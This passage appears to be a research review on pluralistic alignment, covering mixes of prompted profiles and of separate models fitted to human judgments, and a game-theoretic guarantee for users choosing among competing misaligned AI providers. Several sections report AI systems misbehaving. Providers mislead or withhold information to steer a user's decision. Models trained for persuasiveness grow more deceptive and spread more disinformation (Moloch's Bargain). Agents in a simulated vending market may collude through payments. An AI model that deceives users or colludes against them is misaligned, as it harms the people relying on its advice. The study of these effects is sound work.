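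Describing the desired perspective in a prompt may not be the best way to use it. Adams, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Steerable Pluralism*, tested two methods on questions with several possible answers. The target was a list of numbers from 0 to 1 for up to six moral values, including care, fairness and authority. In the first method, the prompt described the target and the model chose an answer. In the second, the model scored every answer on each value, and a formula selected the answer whose scores were closest to the target:

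**distance = √( Σ (score − target)² )**

For example, suppose the target is 1 for care and 0 for authority. An answer that scores 0.8 and 0.6 is 0.63 away from the target, and one that scores 0.6 and 0.1 is 0.41 away, so the formula selects the second. The researchers can save the scores and reuse them for any other target, including all 117,649 combinations of the seven levels they allowed for each value.

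With a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, the scoring method chose the right answer 58.9% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the prompt method. Both results are poor, since guessing would be right half the time. The prompt method did particularly badly when the target was low on every value, because the model kept choosing the more virtuous answer. The scoring method was less affected by this. It was also given worked examples, but adding examples to the prompt method didn't help. These results support having a model score items separately and then combining the scores with arithmetic, as in the experiments with profiles.

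The targets in that study were invented combinations of values, so it doesn't show how well either method would represent a real person. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (2025) has a similar limitation. It had several models score 42,501 Reddit dilemmas from 0 to 1 under each of the five ETHICS perspectives, and these scores could serve as moral profiles. But it combined them to estimate the models' collective opinion, which could be wrong about people even where the models agree.

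Researchers can also steer a model without changing its instructions much. *Steering LLMs Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (2026) compares persona prompts with activation steering, which adds a chosen pattern to the model's internal activity while it answers. Activation steering could add profiles to a pool, but it requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial providers don't offer.

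### Choosing a benchmark

The right human data depend on what the mix is supposed to match:

| Dataset | What people provided | What it is good for |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ETHICS | Agreed labels for clear cases, and some ranked pairs | Finding prompts that produce obviously bad judgments |
| Moral Dilemma Dataset | Many verdicts on each real dilemma, with reasons | Fitting a mix to a population that disagrees |
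| Greatest Good Benchmark | Average ratings of nine general statements | Comparing overall moral attitudes |

The best data for testing utility functions would be ratings from the same people on many cases, because ratings show how strongly each person feels. The share of people who call an act wrong doesn't show this, because even if 90% do, they may all consider it a minor fault. The ETHICS dataset has about 1,000 contentious scenarios, which would be more informative than its clear cases if researchers had people's votes on them.

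*One Model, Many Morals* (2025) compares models' moral judgments with those people made in their own languages and finds only a partial match. A mix of profiles fitted to English-speaking Reddit users may therefore need new weights or new prompts for another population.

The other concern is contamination, where a model has seen the test items in training. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) explains that new benchmarks quickly spread through code repositories and forums, so developers struggle to keep them out of training data. ETHICS has been public since 2020. Remembered labels would mostly make the prompts agree with each other when the target is model-made, but with a human target they could let a model repeat people's answers without being able to predict them on new cases.

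Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rewrite each Reddit post, then asked it three times whether the rewritten post still looked like it came from the forum. They kept only the 7.2% of posts that it never recognised. This reduces the problem of memorisation, but another model might recognise more of the posts. Making small edits to the scenarios is a useful additional check. Thomas and colleagues changed "put shampoo in her coffee" to "put sugar in her coffee", which reverses the right answer, so a model that had memorised the original label would get the new version wrong. GPT-4.1 was only about 2 percentage points less accurate on the edited scenarios with the prompts that gave its steadiest results.

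### The missing experiment

None of these studies fits weights for a pool of prompted profiles to human moral judgments and then tests the weighted mix on new dilemmas. The Moral Dilemma Dataset would make this fairly easy. Running 100 prompts on 1,618 dilemmas would take 161,800 short model calls. Collecting newer dilemmas would guard against contamination.

Researchers should write the prompts before looking at the test dilemmas. Some prompts should reword an instruction to answer as an everyday person, some should assign a moral role, and others should focus on a single value. For each prompt, researchers would record the probability that the model calls the behaviour acceptable. The target is the share of people who approve, so a score from 0 to 100 would be less suitable because a 70 could mean mild approval.

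With probabilities, the convex weights can also be read as shares of the population. If 70% of people judge like a profile that accepts an act with probability 0.9, and 30% like one that accepts it with probability 0.2, the expected share who accept the act is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Fitting the weights means finding the shares that best explain people's verdicts across all the dilemmas. These shares needn't correspond to real groups, because different mixtures can predict the same verdicts.

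The researchers would fit the weights on most topics and test them on the rest, so that the mix couldn't succeed just by learning how people judge, say, wedding disputes. They would compare the mix with the best single prompt after rescaling, repeated answers to that prompt, the plain average and the method of Russo and colleagues. Predicting an even split on every dilemma would be another useful baseline. They should report results separately for dilemmas with high and low agreement, and allow for noise in the human shares. With 32 verdicts on an evenly divided dilemma, chance alone adds 0.25/32, or about 0.008, to the expected squared error.

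The most informative step would be to fit the same profiles again, this time to the model's own answers under the original everyday-person prompt. If the mix improves on the best single profile by about half for both targets, the prompts cover much of the moral disagreement among people. If it improves by that much only for the model's answers, the success on ETHICS came mostly from using the same model for both sides of the comparison.

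A smaller version could test predictions of individuals' decisions. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) uses data from 132 people who each made 40 decisions about which patient should receive a kidney. The researchers show a model 20 of a person's decisions, ask it to predict the other 20, and compare its accuracy with that of simple statistical models trained on the same 20. The same test would work for a mix of profiles. Because there are so few decisions per person, the mix should combine only five or six profiles with clearly different priorities, such as one that favours younger patients and another that favours those who would benefit most.

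## Whether separately built models differ as prompted ones do

The prompt experiments use many profiles from one model as a stand-in for a market of systems built by different companies. Real systems could be more alike than the prompted profiles, because companies train on similar data with similar methods. They could also differ in ways that no rewording of a prompt would produce.

### Nine models and one person's answers

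Collina and colleagues tested this with OpinionQA, a dataset of multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys about American cultural and political issues such as race, gender and climate. The dataset contains individual people's answers and the probabilities that nine language models assigned to each answer, so here each profile comes from a different model.

Each person counts as a separate user, with a utility of 1 for the option they chose and 0 for the others, scaled for the number of options as described earlier. The researchers sampled 50 people from each of four survey panels. For each person, they fitted and cross-validated weights for each of the 511 non-empty subsets of the nine models.

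The best non-negative mix consistently had lower error than the best single model, and it usually matched or beat the convex mix and the plain average. Error generally fell as the researchers added models.

Some of this improvement could come from hedging. Suppose two models always put all their probability on opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, and each agrees with the person half the time. Before scaling, each model's squared error is 0 when it agrees and 2 when it doesn't, averaging 1. The mean of their predictions gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so its squared error is always 0.5. This halves the average error, though the mean contains no information about the person.

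A non-negative fit can reduce error even with one model, by scaling down its probabilities. If a fully confident model agrees with the person 60% of the time, its average error is 0.8. Multiplying its probabilities by 0.6 lowers the error to 0.64. As with films and moral scenarios, the paper includes no rescaled single model or constant baseline, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from combining different opinions.

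### Demographic groups as users

In their February 2026 follow-up, Collina and colleagues used demographic groups as the users. A group's utility for an answer is the share of its members who chose it, which is much less noisy than one person's choice. The researchers divided people in nine ways, including by politics, religion and income. They used a 2017 survey on gender and health and a 2021 survey on the economy and democracy.

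Mixes of models with non-negative weights and an offset again fit better than the best single model, and the fit improved with more models, with diminishing returns. Fitted weights helped most when the groups were polarised, as with religion and political party. For race and sex in the 2021 survey, a plain average was almost as good as fitted weights once the pool of models was large.

Some groups stayed harder to fit than others. Among political groups, very conservative people had the largest error in both surveys. Among religious groups, Protestants had the largest error in 2017 and agnostics in 2021. The hardest groups to fit had errors 5 to 20% above the average for their category.

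The researchers also tried the reverse fit, which describes each model's utility as a non-negative mix of the groups' utilities. Some of their theorems need this stronger condition. The errors were 30 to 40% larger, but the comparison is rough because the two fits have different targets.

The reverse fit also shows which groups each model covers. For political ideology, even the model with the best coverage had a weight of only about 1/7 on its least-covered group, and the worst had a weight of less than 1/10,000 on one group. With two or three models in the market, every group was much more likely to have at least one model with a substantial weight on it, though for religious groups this took four or five models.

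Both tests treat a model's survey answers as its provider's utility, but those answers would not show a drug company's interest in selling its own drugs. All nine models date from 2023 or earlier, because OpinionQA dates from 2023.

### Six models and everyday tasks

*Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (Arunasalam, Celik and colleagues, 2025) tested six slightly newer models from OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic and Google on 30 tasks, such as choosing a flight or working out a restaurant bill with a tip. Each model did every task 100 times in August and September 2024, and 100 American crowdworkers did the same tasks once.

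At least some of the six models differed significantly from each other on 27 of the 30 tasks, and all six differed from the crowdworkers on 21. The second result is weaker than it sounds because it compares 100 repeats of one model with 100 different people. One person who did a task 100 times would probably differ from the crowd too.

For a mix, it matters more whether the crowd's average lies within the range of the models' averages:

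| Task | People | Six models | Could a weighted average match people? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Buy fruit at a farmers' market instead of a cheaper chain | 76% | One at 100%, the others at 5% or less | Yes |
| Choose the most eco-friendly flight | 28% | 0% to about 50% | Yes |
| Keep a quotation from the Quran in an email signature | 46% | 0% to about 100% | Yes |
| Add a restaurant tip | 19.1% on average | 9.0% to 18.9% | Just misses |
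| Pay more to a shop that doesn't sell customers' data | 70% | All at 100% | No |
| Suggest English as a Spanish speaker's next language | 56% | All at 0% | No |

A mix also has to match every row with the same weights. Matching the fruit purchases requires a weight of about 0.75 on Claude, the only model that regularly chose the farmers' market. But Claude also chose the eco-friendly flight about half the time, so the mix would choose it at least 37% of the time, while people chose it 28% of the time.

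In April 2025, the researchers paraphrased two of the tasks in three ways. Most outcomes didn't change, so a pool of paraphrases would probably have missed much of the variety among the six models on those tasks. Telling the models they were in Japan lowered their tips only slightly, although people there consider tipping rude.

### Whether newer models share the same values

Two 2026 studies of newer models suggest opposite answers. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) turned 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit into 15,000 multiple-choice questions, each offering four actions that expressed different values, such as security or independence. They counted how often each of ten models, five American and five Chinese, chose each of ten values. The counts correlated at 0.99 or higher for every pair of models, while correlations for pairs of people ranged from −0.79 to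 0.98.

This contrast is partly due to sample size. Most of the models answered all 15,000 questions, while each person answered about 107. For a value chosen 10% of the time, the standard error is about 0.2 percentage points for a model and 2.9 for a person. People's lists would therefore look more varied than the models' even if everyone had the same values. Models with similar totals can also disagree, since two models could choose security equally often but in different situations.

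Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, found much more variety. They gave 12 models and 25 physicians 50 medical dilemmas, each with two reasonable recommendations. In one dilemma, a doctor could hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily, which would protect the patient but override their wishes. The researchers used the choices to estimate how much weight each model or physician gave to autonomy, justice, benefiting the patient and avoiding harm.

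On a measure where 0 means identical, the average distance between two models' weights was 0.100, compared with 0.114 between two physicians'. The difference was not statistically significant, although a moderate difference could go undetected in samples this small. Four models gave autonomy 6 to 13% of the weight, compared with 44% for the physicians as a group. The other eight were closer to the physicians' overall priorities.

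Paraphrasing the value-laden parts of the cases changed fewer than 9% of the models' decisions on average. Repeating the original cases changed 3%. The paraphrases altered the cases, not the instructions, but the results again suggest that rewording produces little of the variety found between models.

The two studies may disagree because they asked different kinds of questions. Many requests for everyday advice have an answer that most people would consider sensible. Chandak and colleagues excluded cases where one option was better on every value, so small differences in priorities could lead to opposite choices. If so, the models on the market could give very similar everyday advice and still give a doctor several different opinions on a hard case.

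If models share values, those values may not be typical of people. *Utility Engineering* found that more capable models had more similar utilities. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that most frontier models are closest to the same human archetype, which lies at the edge of the human range. Proprietary models deviated from the human baseline by 87% on average, and open models by 43%. Adding an open model to a mix of models might therefore improve it more than adding another proprietary one.

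Models from different companies also have a source of variety that paraphrases lack. *Value Leakage* (2026) found that models' answers can reflect a preference for the company that developed them. When each model favours its own developer, combining models can cancel some of the bias, as it did for the two drug companies.

### Shared mistakes and similar answers

Separately built models often make the same mistakes. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini answered 568 forecasting questions, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. The paper cites earlier research that puts the correlation between human forecasters' errors at 0.1 to 0.3, typically. With a correlation of 0.77, averaging any number of similar models would leave at least 77% of a single model's error variance.

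But forecasting errors can be correlated even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose three perfect forecasters all give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen. All three forecasts are 70 points too high, and over many events their errors would be perfectly correlated. The figure of 0.77 therefore reflects both the models' shared mistakes and the unpredictability of the events. The same problem affects the OpinionQA test of individuals, because every model predicts wrongly when a person gives an unexpected answer.

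*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) largely avoids this problem by using multiple-choice questions with known answers. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Pairs did so more often when they shared a developer or base architecture, and when the individual models were more accurate. As models improve, a market may therefore need more of them to provide the same variety.

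Models also write similar text. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) warned that combining models may not produce real diversity. They collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is the maximum.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues found in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) that this measure exaggerates the problem, because answers to the same request typically have a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they express different ideas. Some excess similarity remained, since pairs above 0.8 were two to three times as common in the original data as among answers with different ideas. In a new test with 15 models, 80.5% of the metaphors about time involved a river. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) found the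 effect generally present across 13 languages.

Similar writing is only indirect evidence about utilities, because two models can write alike and still have different preferences. A mix of models benefits most when they do better on different items. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) measured this for how useful answers were to users. Nine models each answered 497 requests five times. General differences in quality between models explained 7.4% of the variation in usefulness, while some models' advantages on particular requests explained 24%. A mix of models, or a choice between them, could use these advantages, although chance differences between repeated answers explained about as much of the variation (25%).

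### How training narrows the range

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. This stage, called post-training, can make models more alike and prompts less effective.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, explain the first effect with the ideal solution to a standard training objective, which rewards preferred answers but penalises moving too far from the original model:

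**new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(β × reward)**

A higher β pushes the model more strongly towards answers with a higher reward. Suppose two answers start out equally likely and one has a reward that is 0.1 higher. The model gives that answer 73% of the time with β = 10 and 99.3% of the time with β = 50. So when a slight majority of raters prefer an answer, the model can end up giving it almost every time, and companies that use similar ratings will push their models towards the same answers.

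To test the second effect, the researchers trained three models to favour one side of various cultural disagreements, such as individualism against collectivism. One was GPT-4.1 mini, which Collina and colleagues used for their film and moral profiles. The favoured side soon dominated the models' ordinary answers, even on new topics. With more training, the models also became worse at taking the other side when prompted to.

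In most of these failures, the models could no longer recognise which answer expressed the requested view. Training them only to recognise such answers restored much of the lost ability and mostly preserved their default opinions. A company could therefore give its model strong defaults and still let prompts override them.

These experiments trained models on one value at a time, unlike commercial post-training. But they show how the models on the market could come to differ more from each other while each one varies less with its prompt. If one company trains for individualism and another for collectivism, customers can get both views, but prompting either model would recover only part of that range. If both companies train for individualism, variety shrinks both between the models and within each one.

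Post-training also reduces variety in broader comparisons. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that current post-training methods make models harder to steer towards subjective judgments and worse at matching the spread of people's answers. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026), post-trained models wrote less varied stories than their original versions, and larger post-trained models generally wrote less varied stories than smaller ones. Models without post-training might add variety to a pool, but they follow instructions poorly, so a prompt that asks only for a score may not work on them.

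### Comparing the two kinds of variety

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, measured the effects of wording and of switching models on the same questions. They asked 12 models ten questions about topics such as religion, trust and national pride. Each model answered under 30 system prompts that varied in tone and in how they described the respondent, and also answered one prompt ten times. For each model and question, they calculated

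**ratio = (spread across repeats + spread across wordings) / spread across models**

The ratio was above 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%). In the rest, the models differed from each other at least as much as the repeats and wordings combined. Changing the wording therefore produced less variety than switching models in most cases, but the gap was often small.

The effect of wording also depends heavily on the model. A change of tone moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.4 units on a map of the world's cultures, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by at most 0.1. Most of the 12 models tested were small, and larger ones may respond differently. In a separate test of 58 prompts and six models, *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025) found that the choice of model usually affected the accuracy of research-quality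 scores more than the choice of prompt did.

Paraphrases of one instruction therefore probably understate the variety among models in a market, while role prompts can overstate it. When Huang and colleagues told four models to act as someone with a particular value, the models chose the matching action about 85% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Ordinary models differed little in how often they chose each value. Prompts can produce a devoted traditionalist and a devoted pleasure-seeker even if no company sells a model with either outlook.

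In the film and moral-scenario experiments by Collina and colleagues, using models from several companies instead of paraphrased prompts might fit a target even better, provided that the models don't all miss in the same direction. The results with moral roles and genre fans are less likely to carry over to separately built models, because those results depend on points of view that the researchers chose to include. To compare the approaches directly, researchers could have ten current models from different companies score the same films under the basic prompt, then compare the best mix of those models with mixes of ten paraphrases and of ten roles. This would take only one short call per film for each model.

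## What a good fit means for a user choosing among AI systems

Even when a mix of AI systems matches a user's preferences, no company sells that mix, so she has to choose among the real systems, each of which may be misaligned. Collina and colleagues prove that a close fit can still protect her if the providers compete to influence her decisions, and she can lose less when the fit is closer.

### The game

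Each provider first commits to a model, much as a company releases a model with fixed weights. The user tests all the models, works out how well she would do with each, and uses only the best one. The user and the AI may know different things. For example, a doctor has examined the patient, while the AI has learned from thousands of similar cases. The doctor talks with the AI and then chooses a treatment.

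The doctor and all the providers, including those she rejected, then receive utility that depends on the treatment and the patient's condition. A drug company profits when she prescribes its drug, even if another company's AI recommended it, and loses when she prescribes a rival's. A company that dislikes the advice she is getting can therefore gain by offering her better advice, as long as it also prefers the new result.

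A set of models is a Nash equilibrium if no provider could do better by changing only its own model. The authors compare the user's utility in equilibrium with what she would get from a perfectly aligned provider, whose utility function matches hers. Even that provider's model might not lead her to the best possible decision, because a short conversation might not convey all the information the model has.

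### A judge and two lawyers

The authors use a courtroom to show that a good fit isn't enough without competition. A defendant is guilty with probability 2/3. Both lawyers know the truth, but the judge doesn't. Their utilities are:

| | Convict the guilty | Convict the innocent | Acquit the guilty | Acquit the innocent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Prosecutor | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
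| Defence lawyer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

The lawyers' utilities add up to the judge's in every column, so the fit is exact.

Suppose each lawyer plans as if the judge had no other source of information. With no evidence, the judge convicts, because convicting has an expected utility of 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3, compared with 4/3 for acquitting. The prosecutor is happy with this and reveals nothing.

The defence lawyer has to reveal some information to win any acquittals. The lawyer does best by calling all the innocent defendants and half the guilty ones innocent. When the judge hears "innocent", the defendant is equally likely to be guilty or innocent, and the judge breaks the tie by acquitting. A third of all defendants are then guilty and convicted, a third are guilty and acquitted, and a third are innocent and acquitted. The judge's expected utility is (2 + 1 + 2)/3 = 5/3.

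Listening to two lawyers with perfectly complementary biases gave the judge 5/3, the same as convicting everyone without listening to either. The lawyers were therefore no help, although knowing the truth would have given the judge 2.

Competition changes this because each lawyer can gain by being more honest than the other:

| What the judge relies on | Judge | Prosecutor | Defence lawyer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
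| The prosecutor, who reveals nothing | 5/3 | 5/3 | 0 |
| The defence lawyer, who misleads about half the guilty | 5/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Either lawyer telling the whole truth | 2 | 4/3 | 2/3 |

If the judge relies on the defence lawyer, the prosecutor can double their utility, from 2/3 to 4/3, by telling the whole truth. If the judge convicts everyone, the defence lawyer can raise their utility from 0 to 2/3 by doing the same. Because the lawyers' utilities add up to the judge's, any result worse for the judge than the truth is also worse for at least one lawyer, who then has a reason to tell the truth.

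### Why she loses at most twice the alignment error

The general proof works the same way but allows for an imperfect fit. Under the market alignment condition, some weighted mix of the providers' utilities, plus a constant c, is always within ε of the user's utility. Let V be her expected utility with a perfectly aligned provider's model, and E her expected utility in some equilibrium.

1. Suppose she loses more than 2ε, so that E is less than V − 2ε.
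2. Any provider could switch to the model that a perfectly aligned provider would offer. She would choose that model, because V is greater than E, and the result would be the same whichever provider switched.
3. In equilibrium, no provider gains by switching. Each provider's expected utility with the aligned model is therefore no higher than its current expected utility.
4. Multiply each provider's inequality by its weight and add them up. The mix's expected utility with the aligned model is also no higher than it is now.
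5. Since the mix plus c is within ε of her utility, the mix's expected utility is at least V − c − ε with the aligned model and at most E − c + ε now.
6. Therefore V − c − ε ≤ E − c + ε, which means that E is at least V − 2ε. This contradicts the first step, so she can't lose more than 2ε.

The alignment error counts twice because the mix can underrate the result she would get from the aligned model and overrate the one she gets now. If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, she loses at most 0.10.

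The theorem also covers a monopoly. If the only provider's utility function is within 0.2 of the user's, she can lose up to 0.4. If rivals enter and some mix of all the providers' utility functions is within 0.05 of hers, the limit falls to 0.10. A mix that fits better than the best single model therefore gives her a stronger guarantee, even though she still uses only one model. Badly misaligned newcomers can't weaken the guarantee, because the mix can give them zero weight.

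A small ε doesn't guarantee the right decision when the options are close in value. In the earlier example with the generic drug, the smallest possible ε was 0.075, so the doctor could lose up to 0.15. She valued the generic only 0.05 more than drug A, so the theorem doesn't rule out her prescribing drug A.

The second step also assumes that every provider can offer the aligned model, but a company with worse data might be unable to, even if it wanted to. In their follow-up, Collina and colleagues allow providers to have different information, and compare the user's utility with what she would get from an aligned model that uses only the information all the providers have. This standard is much lower if one company knows far more than the others.

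### Consulting all the models

In the paper's other two results, the user can talk to every AI before she decides. In one of them, she again loses at most 2ε, provided that a perfectly aligned model could lead her to the action that is best given everything she and the AIs know. This condition holds if, for example, the model can tell her all its information. She would then take the same action whichever provider had informed her, so the proof still works.

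In the other, an aligned model only has to give her a good estimate of how useful each action would be. In return, she has to honestly report her current estimates in each round of the conversation and choose each action with a probability proportional to e^(λ × its estimated utility). This way of choosing, called quantal response, prevents a tiny change in her estimates from completely changing her decision. It lowers her expected utility by at most the natural logarithm of the number of actions, divided by λ. With 10 actions and λ = 50, the loss is at most 0.05.

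This result also assumes that her information and the AI's are substitutes, so that knowing one makes the other less valuable. This is usually true of two doctors' readings of the same scan, but not of two halves of a password.

The guarantee is too weak to be practical. With 10 actions, the formulas require about 600 trillion rounds of conversation to guarantee a 95% probability that her estimates are within 0.1 of the right values. Real conversations may reach that accuracy in far fewer rounds, but the theorem doesn't show that they will.

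### Simulated markets

Collina and colleagues also simulated the version of the game in which the user picks one AI. They used small tables listing how much the user and five or six providers value each action in each state. The user has no information of her own, and each provider's model recommends an action for each state.

Every provider starts by offering the advice it likes best, and the user picks the offer that is best for her. The other providers then take turns making counter-offers, each better for both the user and the provider making it. This process, called best-response dynamics, ends when no provider can make such an offer.

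One of the invented tables has three states. Her favourite action in each state is worth 0.92 to her, and a safe action is worth 0.78 in all of them. Three of the providers value the safe action at 0.70. Each also values her favourite action at 0.95 in one state, a different one for each provider, but at only 0.10 in the other two. If the states are equally likely, competition between these three goes as follows:

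| Offer | User | Provider 1 | Provider 2 | Provider 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider 1 recommends her favourite in state 1 and the safe action otherwise | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Provider 2 recommends her favourites in states 1 and 2 and the safe action in state 3 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Provider 3 recommends her favourite in every state | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The user gets the best possible advice. The theorem guarantees less than this, because no mix of these three providers matches her preferences closely. The providers do badly, since each would have had 0.70 if all three had always recommended the safe action.

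The researchers simulated markets of different sizes and searched for the equilibrium worst for the user. Her utility never fell below the theorem's limit. It was usually above the limit but sometimes equalled it, so no better guarantee is possible in general. Her utility was higher when ε was lower, and adding a second provider often raised it a lot.

They built another table from MovieLens. The user's utility for a film is its average rating among all viewers, and each of the six providers' utilities is the average rating among fans of a different genre. A fan is someone who rated at least 20 films in the genre, with an average of four stars or more. The states are the six genres, and in each one the providers recommend one of its three most-rated films. In about a quarter of the markets drawn from this table, counter-offers led to a better result for the user than the worst equilibrium.

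But in this market, even a monopoly would lower the user's average utility by less than 0.01 if the genres are equally likely. Her favourite films have an average utility of 0.850, and romance fans' favourites, which are the worst for her, average 0.842. The choice of provider matters more in the invented table, where following the advice that the worst provider likes best would give her only about 0.55, compared with 0.92 for the best advice.

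### Average error and the worst case

The theorem depends on the largest error, ε, while the tests on films and moral scenarios measure average error. Suppose a mix matches the user perfectly on 999 items and is wrong by the full length of a 0-to-1 scale on one. Its mean squared error is 0.001, and its root mean squared error is about 0.03. But ε is 1, so the theorem only limits the loss to 2, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1.

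The proof also works under a weaker condition. As Collina and colleagues point out, the mix only has to be close on the outcomes that can happen in equilibrium or with the aligned model. It can miss in individual cases if it is close on average over those outcomes. If the benchmark contained the same outcomes in the same proportions, the typical miss of 0.03 could replace ε, and the user would lose at most about 0.06.

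A random sample of films doesn't meet this requirement, because an AI that recommends films chooses from the top of its list. Suppose all the recommendations come from 10 of the 1,000 films. If the one bad miss is among them, the mean squared error on those ten is 0.1, and the typical miss is 0.32. The limit on her loss is then about 0.63.

Overrated films are especially likely to cause this problem. If the mix overrates a film, the providers as a group like it more than the user does, so competition between them may not stop them from recommending it. The benchmarks would be more useful if they also included the error on the items each profile scores highest and the largest error on any single item.

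The reported improvements also look smaller when we convert them into guarantees. The 75% reduction in mean squared error for films halves the typical error, and the 52% reduction for moral scenarios lowers it by 31%. Even if the benchmark items were perfectly representative, the user's possible loss would fall by these smaller proportions.

### Many users with different goals

A provider may want different things from different users. In their follow-up, Collina and colleagues found that the outcome then depends on whether providers can personalise their models. A chatbot that remembers its users can treat each one differently. They call a model anonymous if it works the same way for everyone, as a model that anyone can download does.

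Suppose two rival firms can each pick one of 20 investments, only one of which will pay off. The right choice is worth 1 to a firm, a wrong one is worth 0, and staying out is worth 0.1. A blind guess has an expected utility of only 0.05, so a firm without information stays out.

Two AI providers know the right investment, and each has a stake in one of the firms. The first provider gets 0.25 if firm 1 chooses correctly and 0.75 if firm 2 stays out. The second gets the same amounts with the firms reversed. Each firm's utility is then a non-negative combination of what the two providers want from it, so the many-user version of the market alignment condition holds exactly.

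| | Each firm | Each provider |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anonymous models that reveal nothing | 0.1 | 0.75 |
| Anonymous models that reveal the right investment | 1 | 0.25 |
| Personalised models, after competition | 1 | 0.25 |

With anonymous models, a provider can't inform its own firm without also informing the rival. Informing both would lower the provider's utility from 0.75 to 0.25, so staying silent is an equilibrium, and both firms stay out.

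When providers can personalise their models, they no longer stay silent. The first provider can raise its utility from 0.75 to 1 by telling only firm 1 the truth, and the second can do the same with firm 2. Both firms then learn the truth, which leaves both providers worse off than before. With personalised models, every user provably gets close to what an aligned model would give her in every equilibrium. The proof is almost the same as for one user, because a provider can now improve its offer to one person without changing anyone else's.

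Anonymous models can work under a stronger condition, which requires each provider's utility to be close to a non-negative combination of its users' utilities. The users are then safe if every provider could reveal everything it knows. But this condition was harder to meet in the survey fits, and a single new user can undermine it. In one example, a provider wants a newcomer not to act, so it stops sharing information, and the existing user's utility falls from 1 to 2/3. With personalised models, newcomers don't affect the guarantee for existing users.

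The theory assumes that each user knows how well her own personalised version of every model serves her. In practice, she may not be able to learn this from published test results, because the testers may have received a different version. Personalisation could also make users worse off under a monopoly, because the provider can tailor misleading advice to each user without the risk that a rival will offer her something better.

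### Choosing by impression

The theorem assumes the user knows how much each model will benefit her. We can extend the proof to a user who misjudges each model's value by up to η. An aligned model could still win her over if she were losing more than 2η, so the most she can lose is the larger of 2ε and 2η. If ε is 0.02 and η is 0.1, the limit is 0.2, and a better fit wouldn't lower it.

Competition might also make her judgments less accurate. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that would win over an audience. The audience was twenty people simulated by GPT-4o mini, who compared two messages at a time and picked the one they preferred. One training method taught the models to imitate the winning messages, and the other also taught them to predict what the audience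 thought of the messages.

Both methods generally made the models more persuasive, raising their win rates against the untrained versions by up to 7.5 percentage points. For nine of the ten combinations of model and harmful behaviour, training also increased the behaviour, although the researchers had told the models to stay truthful:

| Behaviour | Model | Before training | After training, by method |
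| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Misrepresenting a product | Qwen | 0.9% | 1.4% and 1.3% |
| Misrepresenting a product | Llama | 2.3% | 2.4% and 2.6% |
| Disinformation in election messages | Qwen | 5.7% | 7.0% and 7.2% |
| Disinformation in election messages | Llama | 5.1% | 6.4% and 6.4% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.7% | 4.0% and 4.8% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Llama | 7.8% | 6.6% and 5.5% |

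The effects on sales pitches are small. Across 1,024 test products, Qwen's misleading pitches rose from about 9 to 13 or 15. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these results come from different experiments. The training method that produced the 6.3% gain increased deception by only 5.7%. The rise in Qwen's social media disinformation is much harder to dismiss.

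Real people also preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them over the old ones in 56% of 925 comparisons. Like the simulated audience, they saw only the descriptions and never found out whether the products were any good.

The study's models also had a different goal from the providers in the theorem. Those providers care about what the user does, and being chosen is only a way to influence it, whereas El and Zou rewarded their models only for being chosen. That reward is harmless or even helpful if users judge accurately, because models then win by serving them well, but it favors persuasion if users judge by impressions. A hospital could protect itself by testing each AI on past cases with known outcomes, instead of asking its doctors which answers they prefer.

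### Competitors who cooperate

Providers in the theorem choose their models independently, but they may have reason to cooperate. In the market with three providers, an agreement to recommend the safe action everywhere would raise each provider's utility from 0.38 to 0.70 and lower the user's from 0.92 to 0.78. Any provider could gain at first by breaking the agreement, but the others could then retaliate, and all three would be back at 0.38. Companies that compete for years might therefore keep the agreement.

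Cooperation of this kind still can't leave the user more than 2ε worse off. If it did, at least one provider would do better by leaving and permanently offering the aligned model. The agreement in the example is possible only because ε is large there. The danger is an agreement backed by payments or threats, which can make it worthwhile for every provider to stay.

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied AI agents that could make such payments. The agents, based on 13 recent models, ran competing vending machine businesses in 20 simulations, each covering one year. They could email each other and transfer money or products. Their instructions told them to run a profitable business and did not mention honesty or collusion.

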